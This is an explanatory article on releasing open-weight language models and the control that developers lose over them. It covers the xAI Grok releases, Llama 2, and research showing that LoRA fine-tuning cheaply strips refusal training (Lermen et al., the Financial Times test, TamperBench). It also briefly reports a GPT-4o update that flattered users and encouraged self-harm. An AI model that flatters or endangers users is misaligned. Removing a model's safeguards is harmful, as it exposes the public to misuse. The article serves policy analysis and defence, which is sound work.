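# Free release of earlier AI language models: how users adapt them without safeguards, and what control remains

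## What changes when a model can be downloaded

A large language model is a computer program that writes text or code in reply to a request. Most people know such models through chatbots like ChatGPT, which runs on servers controlled by its developer, the American company OpenAI. Some developers also publish models as files that anyone can copy, often releasing an older or weaker model while continuing to sell access to their best. People who download the file can retrain the model for their own purposes at modest cost, and some retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer cannot see them do this or take the file back. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much danger such releases add and what anyone can still do once the file is out.

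### Weights and who holds them

The file contains the model's weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Training, which sets those numbers, is the expensive part. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that the company published in August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips to train. It fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. A small actor, meaning a person or group that can rent or own a few graphics processors but could never train a leading model from scratch, therefore gets the result of that training for free. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some published models need specialised hardware while others run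 on a personal device.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while users reach a closed model only through the developer's app or programming interface. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, training data and code are all public without restriction. Some closed models allow fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples, but customers do this on the provider's computers, by methods the provider has picked. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that this kind of fine-tuning can also wear away a model's safeguards. With a closed model, however, the provider is in a position to notice.

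Most downloadable models are open-weight, though many people wrongly call them "open source". Lambert (2026), in a Harvard lecture titled *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for models released with their training data and code, such as Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo, which Lambert helped to build at the institute Ai2. The better-known families, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, are only open-weight. Without the training data, outsiders can run and alter a model but cannot rebuild it, and they have trouble tracing the source of a particular fact or bias.

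Licences also differ. The gpt-oss models carry a standard permissive licence that lets users modify, sell and redistribute them. Other developers write their own conditions. The licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in revenue. Llama comes with a list of unacceptable uses. These conditions are contractual, and Lambert says many have yet to be tested in court. Kapoor and colleagues add that malicious users can ignore them. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models let the company restrict use remotely, though it is hard to see how it could have done that to a copy on a computer with no internet connection. Google switched to a permissive licence for Gemma 4.

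### Free to use, or free to take

The word "free" covers two different offers, and ChatGPT shows why price is a poor guide to them. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). Luna was the smallest model in its family. Subscribers, who pay from $20 a month for the Plus plan according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, had the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, and in October they got GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's pages conflict on which model free users had after that. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced GPT-6 Luna for them, but a help page from later that month, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, still listed GPT-5.6 Luna.

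If the help page was right, people who paid nothing were chatting with a model that was smaller than the paid one and a generation older. OpenAI kept Luna's weights and handled every request on its own servers, so these users had free access to Luna but no copy of it. OpenAI made the unlimited chats "subject to abuse-prevention safeguards" and described GPT-5.6 as having protections trained into the model "along with real-time checks and monitoring". It could also restrict a user who broke the rules, or replace Luna for everybody without asking them. OpenAI had this control because it held the weights, regardless of the model's age or price. If users had downloaded the model for free, OpenAI could not have run those checks, restricted their use or replaced their copies.

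### Three meanings of "earlier"

"Earlier" is about as ambiguous as "free". The clearest case is a superseded model, a developer's former main product that it publishes after a newer one has replaced it, as xAI did with versions of its Grok chatbot. Because the model has already run as a service, the developer has had the chance to see how customers used and misused it before deciding to release the weights.

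OpenAI built its gpt-oss models for download, rather than releasing a retired main product, and kept stronger models on its own servers. In OpenAI's tests, the larger gpt-oss model beat o3-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models, and came close to o4-mini, a newer small one. It scored 81.3 per cent on a test of knowledge in 14 languages, against 88.8 for the full-sized o3. People call such a model "earlier" only because the company's closed models have already passed its level of ability.

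The remaining sense concerns a new open-weight model, usually from a different company, that matches what the best closed models could do some months before. The delay is the lag, and by 2026 it had become short: Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, of four to seven months in cyber abilities. It can also surprise the people who estimate it. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a seller of closed models with an obvious interest in the comparison, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks. (Benchmarks are standard tests, and a good score on several of them is not the same as equal skill at breaking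 into computers, so the two statements do not flatly contradict each other.)

The three cases differ in who controls the release. A company that publishes a superseded model or a weaker version of its current model decides when to release it and how capable it is, and can hold it back if its own tests raise concerns. When a rival publishes a model that has caught up, the company selling the closed model has no control over the release. By withholding its own weights, it has only delayed public access to that level of ability for as long as the rival took to catch up.

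### Two layers of protection

Developers of hosted models put safeguards in both the model and the service around it. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it declines harmful requests, and a downloaded copy includes those changes. Service-side safeguards run on the provider's computers. A filter may check a request for signs of misuse before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. The provider can also look for patterns across many requests and close the accounts of people who repeatedly attempt misuse.

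Of a model's safeguards, only the refusal training remains after a download. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it told businesses that in some contexts they would "need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protection of its hosted products. It called its document a model card rather than the usual system card because other people would be building the systems. Some protections make little sense without a hosted service. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes training the model to avoid romantic roleplay with users believed to be under 18, and reinforcing that training with system-level protections. A downloaded model comes with no account from which a provider could guess the user's age.

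A developer can publish a filter along with the weights. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, anyone can easily disable such a filter, but it still guards against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and it spares honest developers the work of building their own.

That leaves refusal training as nearly the only safeguard against a determined user, and it is poorly suited to the job. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence that fine-tuning can remove it. Fine-tuning with no bad intent can also weaken it, so a firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork may end up with a less guarded model than it downloaded. In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and the realistic aim is to make this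 onerous. A cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get any model, open or closed, past a refusal, but a closed model has a second layer of safeguards that may catch what gets through, which a downloaded model usually lacks.

### The powers a provider gives up

Control over a model consists of five powers. A provider has all five over a hosted model and largely loses them over a downloaded one.

| Power | Model on the provider's servers | Downloaded copy |
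|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The provider can review requests and answers | The developer sees nothing by default |
| Filter | Software can block a request or an answer | The user can switch off any filter |
| Ban | The provider can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Update | One change reaches every user | Only users who choose the new version get it |
| Withdraw | The provider can switch the model off | Existing copies go on working |

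Casper and colleagues illustrate the loss of control with two of OpenAI's own releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could only have published a corrected file and asked everyone to switch. OpenAI had already acknowledged that after release it would have no way to add protections or revoke access, even if attackers fine-tuned the models to cause harm.

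Governments also lose some control when a model can be downloaded. In 2026 the United States restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Such an order works because a company receives it and can turn off the service. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

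A developer who regrets releasing a model can still slow its spread, but can't reverse it. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where users run open-weight models: their own machines, rented general-purpose computers, and companies that specialise in hosting models. The specialised hosts know which models their customers use, and could monitor or filter them in cooperation with the developer. Download sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can also remove a file. Bengio and colleagues think removal is a real barrier to casual misusers, though a motivated person can find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

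Developers cannot monitor downloaded models, so nobody has a full record of what people do with them. Casper and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to managing the risk, because researchers cannot readily measure harms or benefits, or work out where to intervene. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weaker evidence that an open-weight model is not being misused than it would be for a closed model.

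Keeping a model closed does not guarantee control either. Filters miss things, and control depends on the weights staying secret, because a thief who copied them would have the developer's most capable model without any service-side safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they judged that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

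### What users gain

A developer cannot monitor a downloaded model, but this also means a hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential records to another company. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, names data privacy, lower cost and greater control as the reasons organisations are adopting open-weight models, and criticises many of them for not dealing with the risks. Lower cost matters most to groups that could never pay to train a model themselves. They can adapt a published one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, two uses that Bengio and colleagues mention.

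Researchers need the weights for much of their work on how models function and where they fail, including safety research. They also need models to remain available. Companies regularly retire closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that this has already undermined reproducibility, since nobody can rerun an experiment on a retired model. Filters can also obstruct research. One team needed a model without them to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech.

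A business has a similar reason to want its own copy. A provider may change a model, raise its price, retire it or, as Anthropic's customers found, suspend it at short notice. A downloaded copy stays as it was. That permanence also worries critics of open release, and a developer cannot give it to hospitals without also giving it to fraudsters.

### Marginal risk

Weighing a release requires estimating its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what is already possible with existing models and other tools. Showing that someone could misuse the model isn't enough. For example, if a model can recite accurate facts about a dangerous microbe but the same facts are on Wikipedia, publishing the weights adds little risk from those facts, however alarming the answers look.

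Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attacker, establishes how much of that harm already happens without open models, and reviews existing defences. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models make the harm worse, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. The method does not always favour release. It pointed to considerable added risk from open image models, which people had fine-tuned to make sexual pictures of specific individuals. It pointed to low added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but that finding dates from February 2024 and is no guide to the models of late 2026.

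A new open-weight model may add a great deal of risk compared with a web search, but hardly any compared with last month's open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of increases that each look acceptable can compound into a substantial one. In a hypothetical case where each of ten releases adds 5 per cent more risk compared with the model before it, the total rises by about 63 per cent.

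How much risk the release of an earlier model adds depends on how it compares with the models people can already download, not with its developer's newest product. A model may be far behind what its developer now sells and still be more capable than anything available for download, in which case releasing it gives attackers new capabilities. If stronger open-weight models are already available, an attacker has little reason to use it.

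## xAI's release of superseded Grok models

Elon Musk's company xAI sells access to its Grok chatbot, partly through subscriptions to Musk's social network X. It has also published the weights of two earlier Grok models, and Musk has promised a third. The releases show why a company might give away an old model, how much control the company keeps through a licence, and whether an old model is safe to publish.

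### Grok-1 and Grok 2.5

xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024, six days after Musk said it would. The model has 314 billion weights, according to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), and nobody had made a larger language model public before, according to Asif, Choi and colleagues' *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1* (2024). Musk was in a public fight with OpenAI at the time. He had sued the company, and OpenAI had responded with old emails in which, as Data Phoenix's *xAI is releasing the base model weights and network architecture of Grok-1* recounts, he seemed to accept that it would not publish all its research. Releasing Grok gave him an answer to that. xAI used a standard permissive licence, Apache 2.0.

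The Grok-1 file held a base model, which has completed only the first and longest stage of training. In that stage a model learns to predict the next piece of text, so a base model continues whatever a user types. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions of the same kind. Developers add refusal training later, so Grok-1 had none to remove. X's paying subscribers were using a version that xAI had tuned for conversation. Anyone who wanted a chatbot from the download had to do that tuning themselves and could leave out the refusals. This made the model awkward for casual users but would not stop someone who knew how to fine-tune it.

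Grok 2.5 followed in August 2025. Musk described it as xAI's best model of 2024, and Hugging Face lists it as Grok 2. By then xAI had already replaced it with Grok 3, in February 2025, and then with Grok 4, which some people could use for free within limits. This time xAI published a finished chatbot model, so downloaders got whatever refusal training it had received. Outsiders can't easily tell how much that was. The model card, xAI's *Grok 2*, explains how to download and start the model but reports no safety tests.

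Neither model runs on an ordinary home computer. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, estimated that Grok-1 needs about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory, roughly ten times what a top gaming card has. The Grok 2.5 files take up about 500 gigabytes, and xAI's instructions call for eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes each. A small actor could still rent such a machine by the hour, and other people have posted ten compressed versions of Grok 2.5 that need less memory. Size is therefore a bigger obstacle for hobbyists than for someone with a few hundred dollars and a reason to want this particular model.

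### The missing Grok 3

When Musk announced the release of Grok 2.5, he wrote that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months", which meant February 2026. That month, an X user asked him whether this was still going to happen, and he replied "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treated the reply as fulfilling the pledge, though Musk had only restated it. In mid-July, five months after his target date, It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* (2026) found no sign of Grok 3 on Hugging Face.

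xAI did publish other things in 2026. In January it released the code that ranks posts in X's "For You" feed, and in May it updated that code. On 15 July it released the source code of Grok Build, a program that writes software with the help of a Grok model. Publishing source code has its uses: Willison (2026) looked through Grok Build and found remnants of a function that used to upload users' material to Google's cloud, apparently now disabled. But the Grok Build code does not give anyone the weights of a Grok model. People who count every "open source" announcement from Musk's companies as the same kind of event will overestimate how many models xAI has given away. The number of large Grok models was still two.

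### Why give away the old model

When Grok 3 came out, xAI reserved it for subscribers to X's most expensive plan, and Musk said that Grok 2 would become open source. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* explained that this lets xAI keep its best product exclusive while the older one earns goodwill, attracts free work from independent developers and perhaps brings in new customers for Grok. xAI should lose few sales, because people who pay for a chatbot mostly want the current model.

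xAI probably lost few sales by releasing Grok 2.5, but the release seems to have brought little benefit. In August 2025 developers who wanted a free model had better choices. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* named four Chinese models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, that were already ahead of the other open-weight families. A year later Hugging Face listed seven fine-tuned versions of Grok 2.5 and 7,813 downloads over the previous month, a tiny fraction of the larger gpt-oss model's monthly total. None of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered Grok 2.5, although 92 people had asked for it. Developers may have little use for a model that is released only after it has lost its commercial value.

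That explanation fits Grok 3 less well. By September 2026 xAI had retired it, according to *xAI models*, an online list that tracks the company's retirement notices, and was selling versions up to Grok 4.6. Releasing Grok 3 would no longer have reduced its own sales, though it might have reduced sales of xAI's cheaper current models if customers had found the free model good enough. Rivals could also have studied how xAI built it. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had investors to consider too. Its *S-1/A*, a prospectus for selling shares to the public, lists model weights among the valuable intellectual property that the company could lose to hackers. This suggests that giving weights away is a harder decision for a company that has told investors they are worth protecting. But the passage is a standard warning about theft and does not mention Grok 3, so it is weak evidence about why the release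 never came.

Google courts developers without waiting for a model to become outdated. It sells access to Gemini and publishes Gemma, a separate family of smaller models built from the same research. The first Gemma models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion weights, came out in February 2024, while Gemini was Google's current product. They are small enough to run on a good laptop, so far more developers can try them than can try Grok 2.5, and they are unlikely to replace Gemini for demanding work. But Google has to pay to train Gemma specially, whereas xAI had already paid for Grok 2.5.

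### What the licence can enforce

xAI gave up nearly all legal control over Grok-1, because the Apache licence does not limit what people use the model for and its permission to copy the model is irrevocable. For Grok 2.5 the company wrote its own terms. The version that xAI (2025) dated 4 November lets anyone use, change and share the model for research and other non-commercial purposes. Businesses can use it commercially if they follow xAI's acceptable use policy, which tells them to obey the law, avoid harming people or property, and "respect guardrails". (Beebom called the licence non-commercial, which is too strict a reading.) A business that fine-tuned the model to stop it refusing harmful requests would arguably break the last of those rules, even though the licence allows modification in general.

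The licence also forbids using Grok 2.5, or text it has generated, to train or improve other general-purpose AI models. The ban on training with generated text conflicts with a later clause, under which the agreement places no restrictions on how people use the model's outputs. A cautious company would want xAI to clarify which clause it meant.

The licence makes users responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight", which xAI would run itself if it hosted the model. Anyone who breaks the terms loses the licence immediately and must delete every copy. Disputes go to the courts of Tarrant County, Texas.

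Suppose a software company builds a customer-service product on Grok 2.5 and ignores these terms. If it still displays "Powered by xAI" as required, the label will help xAI find the product. If it doesn't, an employee or a competitor may notice. xAI can locate the company and sue it, the company has money to pay damages, and its customers have lawyers who read licences. The company will probably comply or choose a model with simpler terms.

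Somebody could download the same file under a false name, remove its refusal training and use it to write fraudulent emails. To enforce its terms, xAI would have to learn that this copy exists, connect it to the emails, identify the person and sue them in Texas, though they may well be in another country. The duty to delete the model depends on that person's compliance, and someone already risking prison for fraud has little reason to worry about a breach of contract.

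The licence could still help indirectly against a fraudster. xAI could cite it when asking Hugging Face to take down a modified copy or a hosting company to stop running one, and both businesses have reasons to cooperate. Even so, xAI has the best chance of enforcing the terms that protect its business, such as the ban on training rival models, because they mostly restrain other companies. It has much less chance of enforcing the terms against harmful use, since the people most likely to break them are also the hardest to find.

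### Is an old model a safe model?

Publishing Grok 2.5 was probably low-risk, because stronger open-weight models were already available and most were easier to run. Grok 2.5 was still as capable in August 2025 as it had been when xAI was selling it as its best model.

Grok 3 was stronger than Grok 2.5. In August 2025, Analytics India Magazine described it as comparable to Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released only months before. Publishing Grok 3 at the same time as Grok 2.5 would have added more risk than publishing Grok 2.5 did, although xAI had already replaced both. By its promised release date, Grok 3 was a year old. If open-weight models trailed closed ones in 2025 by close to the four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute later estimated, they had probably caught up with Grok 3 by then, and Musk's failure to release it withheld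 little capability from attackers.

A policy of publishing last year's model can therefore be harmless for several years and then stop being harmless, because each year's model is more capable than the last. In 2026, for example, the United States restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic had a rule of publishing its models after a year, anyone could download both in 2027. They would be superseded by then but would still have every ability that had worried the government. Their age would offer no protection unless other companies had already published equally strong models.

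An old model can also become more useful to attackers over time. People find better ways to fine-tune models and write better software around them, so a copy saved in 2025 can benefit from methods that did not exist when the developer tested it. Defenders improve too, so the overall risk from a published model could rise or fall, and its developer cannot assume that it will only fall.

Waiting helps most when the developer uses the time to learn something. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, then its newest model. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied whether readers believed the model's text and whether extremists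 could adapt it for propaganda. OpenAI also looked for misuse of the versions already available and reported no strong evidence of it before releasing the full model. The approach was limited because others could build the model themselves. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-sized copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Time did not make GPT-2 safe, because the model was as weak in February 2019 as it is now. During the nine months of staged release, OpenAI gathered evidence about what people could do with it and could have stopped the release at any stage if the evidence had been bad, at least until somebody else published an equivalent. Musk's promise to release Grok 3 included a date but no release condition, meaning a test that the model would have to pass before xAI published its weights.

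## Llama 2 and the cost of adapting a downloaded model

Meta announced its first Llama model on 24 February 2023 and restricted access to the weights. Researchers could apply for them, and Meta decided case by case, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan to download the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face three days later, and the site complied. Later that month the code-sharing site GitHub removed a script that fetched the weights. But removing particular copies could not end the sharing, because BitTorrent has no central server for Meta to shut off.

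Like Grok-1, the leaked Llama was a base model, so it had no refusal training to remove. It also performed well for its size. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most language benchmarks. Researchers at Stanford University soon fine-tuned the smallest version at modest cost into Alpaca, which followed instructions about as well as one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

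Meta published Llama 2 that July, and this time it let the public download the weights and allowed many commercial uses. The model came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, each as a base model and as Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. This training used 27,540 written examples and more than 1.4 million human comparisons between pairs of answers, and Meta scored safety separately from helpfulness. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes the largest version as the most capable open-weight model of its day. It also points out that Meta's paper described the safety training in detail without discussing whether more training could undo it.

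### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning starts with an example, such as a question and a good answer to it. The training software measures how likely the model was to produce that answer, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have made it more likely, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. Repeating this over a set of examples makes the model's behaviour more like the examples.

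Ordinary fine-tuning can change any weight in the model. It takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store a running record of the adjustments to each weight as well as the weight itself. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3 this way took 1.2 terabytes. At the same amount of memory per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 480 gigabytes, or six graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each.

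Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheaper method. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids called matrices. Each matrix takes in a list of numbers and turns it into another list. Low-rank adaptation leaves the large matrix, W, unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, alongside it. A condenses the incoming list to a few numbers, and B expands those few into a full-length list of corrections, which the model adds to W's usual output. For an input x, the output becomes

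Wx + BAx

where Wx is the output of the original matrix. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes it.

A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns (8,192 is the width of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1) has 67.1 million weights. If A condenses the list to 16 numbers (a "rank" of 16), A has 16 rows of 8,192 weights and B has 8,192 rows of 16. Each has 131,072 weights, so together they have 262,144, or 0.4 per cent of the number in the original matrix.

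These few weights cannot express every possible change to the large matrix, because every correction has to pass through those 16 numbers. Hu and colleagues guessed that this would rarely matter, because a trained model already has most of what a new task requires and needs only a simple adjustment. In their tests the method did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning or better, and for GPT-3 a rank of one or two could be enough. The method cut the memory for training GPT-3 to 350 gigabytes and shrank the file that stores the changes from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

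Because the file is small, a hospital could keep one copy of a large model and swap in a different 35-megabyte file for each department, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would require it to store a full-sized model for each one. The small size also makes a harmful modification easy to share, since anyone who already has the original model needs only that file.

### Fitting 70 billion weights into memory

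The unchanged weights must still be in memory during training. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to 8 bits halves that, and rounding to 4 bits halves it again, with some loss of precision. The same arithmetic applies to any model, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to the trade publication Forkast.

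| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, smallest (2023) | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Llama 2, largest (2023) | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 400 billion | 800 GB | 400 GB | 200 GB |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

These figures cover only the weights, and training also needs working memory. Lermen and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 takes 70 to 80 gigabytes in total with 8-bit weights and at least 35 with 4-bit weights. Low-rank adaptation and rounding together therefore made it possible to train the model on a single rented data-centre processor. At 4 bits, it needed only slightly more memory than a top gaming card has.

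### Undoing Llama 2's refusals for under $200

In October 2023 Lermen and colleagues reported that they had undone the refusal training of all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200 on renting it and preparing the training examples. The largest model had refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95 per cent) before the change and refused five afterwards. One person read every answer to check for any refusals the automatic count had missed.

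The modified model lost no measurable ability. Its score went from 62 to 63 per cent on a test of general knowledge, and from 82 to 83 per cent on a test of everyday reasoning. Prompting was less effective at overcoming refusals. When Lermen and colleagues tried a simple wording trick on the original models, the models still refused between 35 and 55 per cent of a separate set of harmful requests.

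The experiment mainly measured whether the model answered, and much less how good its answers were. If someone asks for a malicious program and gets one that doesn't run, that still counts as a success for the attacker when the measure is refusals. Lermen and colleagues thought models of that time posed limited danger and were more concerned about later ones. They kept their modified model, training examples and method details private.

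Removing Llama 2's refusals for $200 cost a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a leading model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that Amodei put that training cost at about $100 million in April 2024, or 500,000 times as much. DeepSeek's R1, famous for being cheap, reportedly cost just under $6 million to train, or up to 30,000 times as much. Anthropic had an interest in a high figure, which discourages would-be rivals, and DeepSeek had an interest in a low one, which advertises its efficiency. But even if DeepSeek's figure were ten times too high, training R1 would have cost thousands of times more than removing Llama 2's refusals.

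### Why refusal training is shallow

Removing Llama 2's refusals was cheap because Lermen and colleagues did not have to teach the model the subjects it had refused to discuss. A model picks up most of its knowledge in the first stage of training, which for Llama 2 covered about two trillion words and pieces of words. Refusal training comes later, uses far less material and mostly changes which requests the model will answer. The abilities behind the refusals stay in the weights, so a model that learned chemistry from textbooks retains it after being trained to refuse certain questions about it. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives this as the reason that a small amount of fine-tuning can strip refusals.

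One result of the Llama 2 experiment fits this explanation. Lermen and colleagues asked their modified model 103 questions about copyright, which their training examples had not covered. By their figures, it refused only about 12. If the model had learned to refuse separately for each subject, fine-tuning on other subjects should have left its copyright refusals largely intact. Refusal seems to be closer to a general behavior, which a few examples can weaken across subjects.

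A developer might also try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, so that users who strip out its refusals find nothing harmful. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this is hard once a model has learned the knowledge. *Selective Capability Removal* tested several methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and none both withstood further fine-tuning and preserved useful related skills. Keeping the knowledge out of the training data looks more promising.

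### The same job in 2026

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3, a Meta model from December 2024, in less than ten minutes. It used a free program and no specialist hardware, according to its report, which the Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The modified model answered dangerous questions that the original had refused to discuss.

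Despite needing "no specialist hardware", the newspaper must have used a well-equipped computer or a rented one, because Llama 3.3's 70 billion weights fill 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Noam Schwartz runs Alice, the security company that worked with the newspaper on its tests. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he said a sufficient laptop costs about $400. That is believable for a model with 8 billion weights, which takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, but not for Llama 3.3. Alice tests models for AI developers, so public alarm about unsafe models is good for its business.

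Money was hardly an obstacle in 2023 either, and the bigger change is that removing safeguards now takes less skill. Lermen and colleagues had to prepare examples, set up a training run and check the results, while the newspaper's reporters ran a program that removed the safeguards for them. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing safeguards once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for an average person. The program's developer claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Many users don't even need to run such a program, because other people have published thousands of models with the refusals already removed.

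Google replied that this was a known challenge for all open models and that it tests its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what its models can do and does not release any it considers catastrophic unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Both companies have released open-weight models and have an interest in defending that choice. Neither Google nor the person close to Meta claimed that refusal training would still work after users downloaded and modified a model. Both pointed to testing before release, which is useful only if it measures what a model can do once its refusals are removed.

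The newspaper's test covered only a few models. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench* against nine kinds of modification, with 40 attempts at each combination of model and method. They rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing answers. They counted only modified models that had lost no more than a tenth of their original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under the most effective modification, including five that researchers had specially trained to resist it.

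The limit on damage mattered because a careless modification can ruin a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, the score of one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the knowledge test fell from 59 per cent to 18. That model would comply with almost any request but be little practical help. An attacker can avoid this by trying several modifications and testing the results, as the researchers did, though this adds some work.

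A few of the models had weak safeguards before anyone modified them. One from the French company Mistral scored 0.64 unmodified. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes all 21 as leading models, but the largest had only 8 billion weights, far fewer than the best open-weight models of 2026. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, which reached 0.88 and 0.93. Those trials give no reason to expect refusals to be harder to remove from bigger models, but they don't settle the question for models with trillions of weights.

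### Losing safeguards by accident

Some users remove safeguards without meaning to. Harmless fine-tuning, one of the nine modifications Hossain and colleagues tested, also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. For one Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the harmfulness score averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. The lower figure probably overstates the effect for a typical company, because Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that did the most harm, even when the examples were innocent, while a company would choose settings to get good results on its own task.

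One likely reason for the damage is that ordinary training examples almost always show the model doing what somebody asked. If a bank fine-tunes a model on thousands of complaint letters and its staff's replies, almost none of the examples will show a refusal, so the model may become more willing to answer everything. The bank would have no reason to notice, since its own tests will be about complaints.

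If only trained staff use the model, this may do little harm. It matters more if the bank puts the model on its public website or shares it and others build on it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues that a developer's safety tests apply only to the exact model tested, and that nobody has to repeat them on versions that other people make. The bank can protect itself by running safety tests both before and after fine-tuning and by adding its own filters. These precautions cost little compared with the rest of the project, but the bank has to know that it needs them.

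### Fine-tuning a closed model

OpenAI and other sellers of closed models have offered fine-tuning as a paid service, which can also be used to weaken a model's safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20. This was far cheaper than the Llama 2 experiment, partly because OpenAI supplied the hardware and software. In *Illusory Safety* (February 2025), the research group FAR.AI reported that the newest models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning were vulnerable too. Those services may have improved since.

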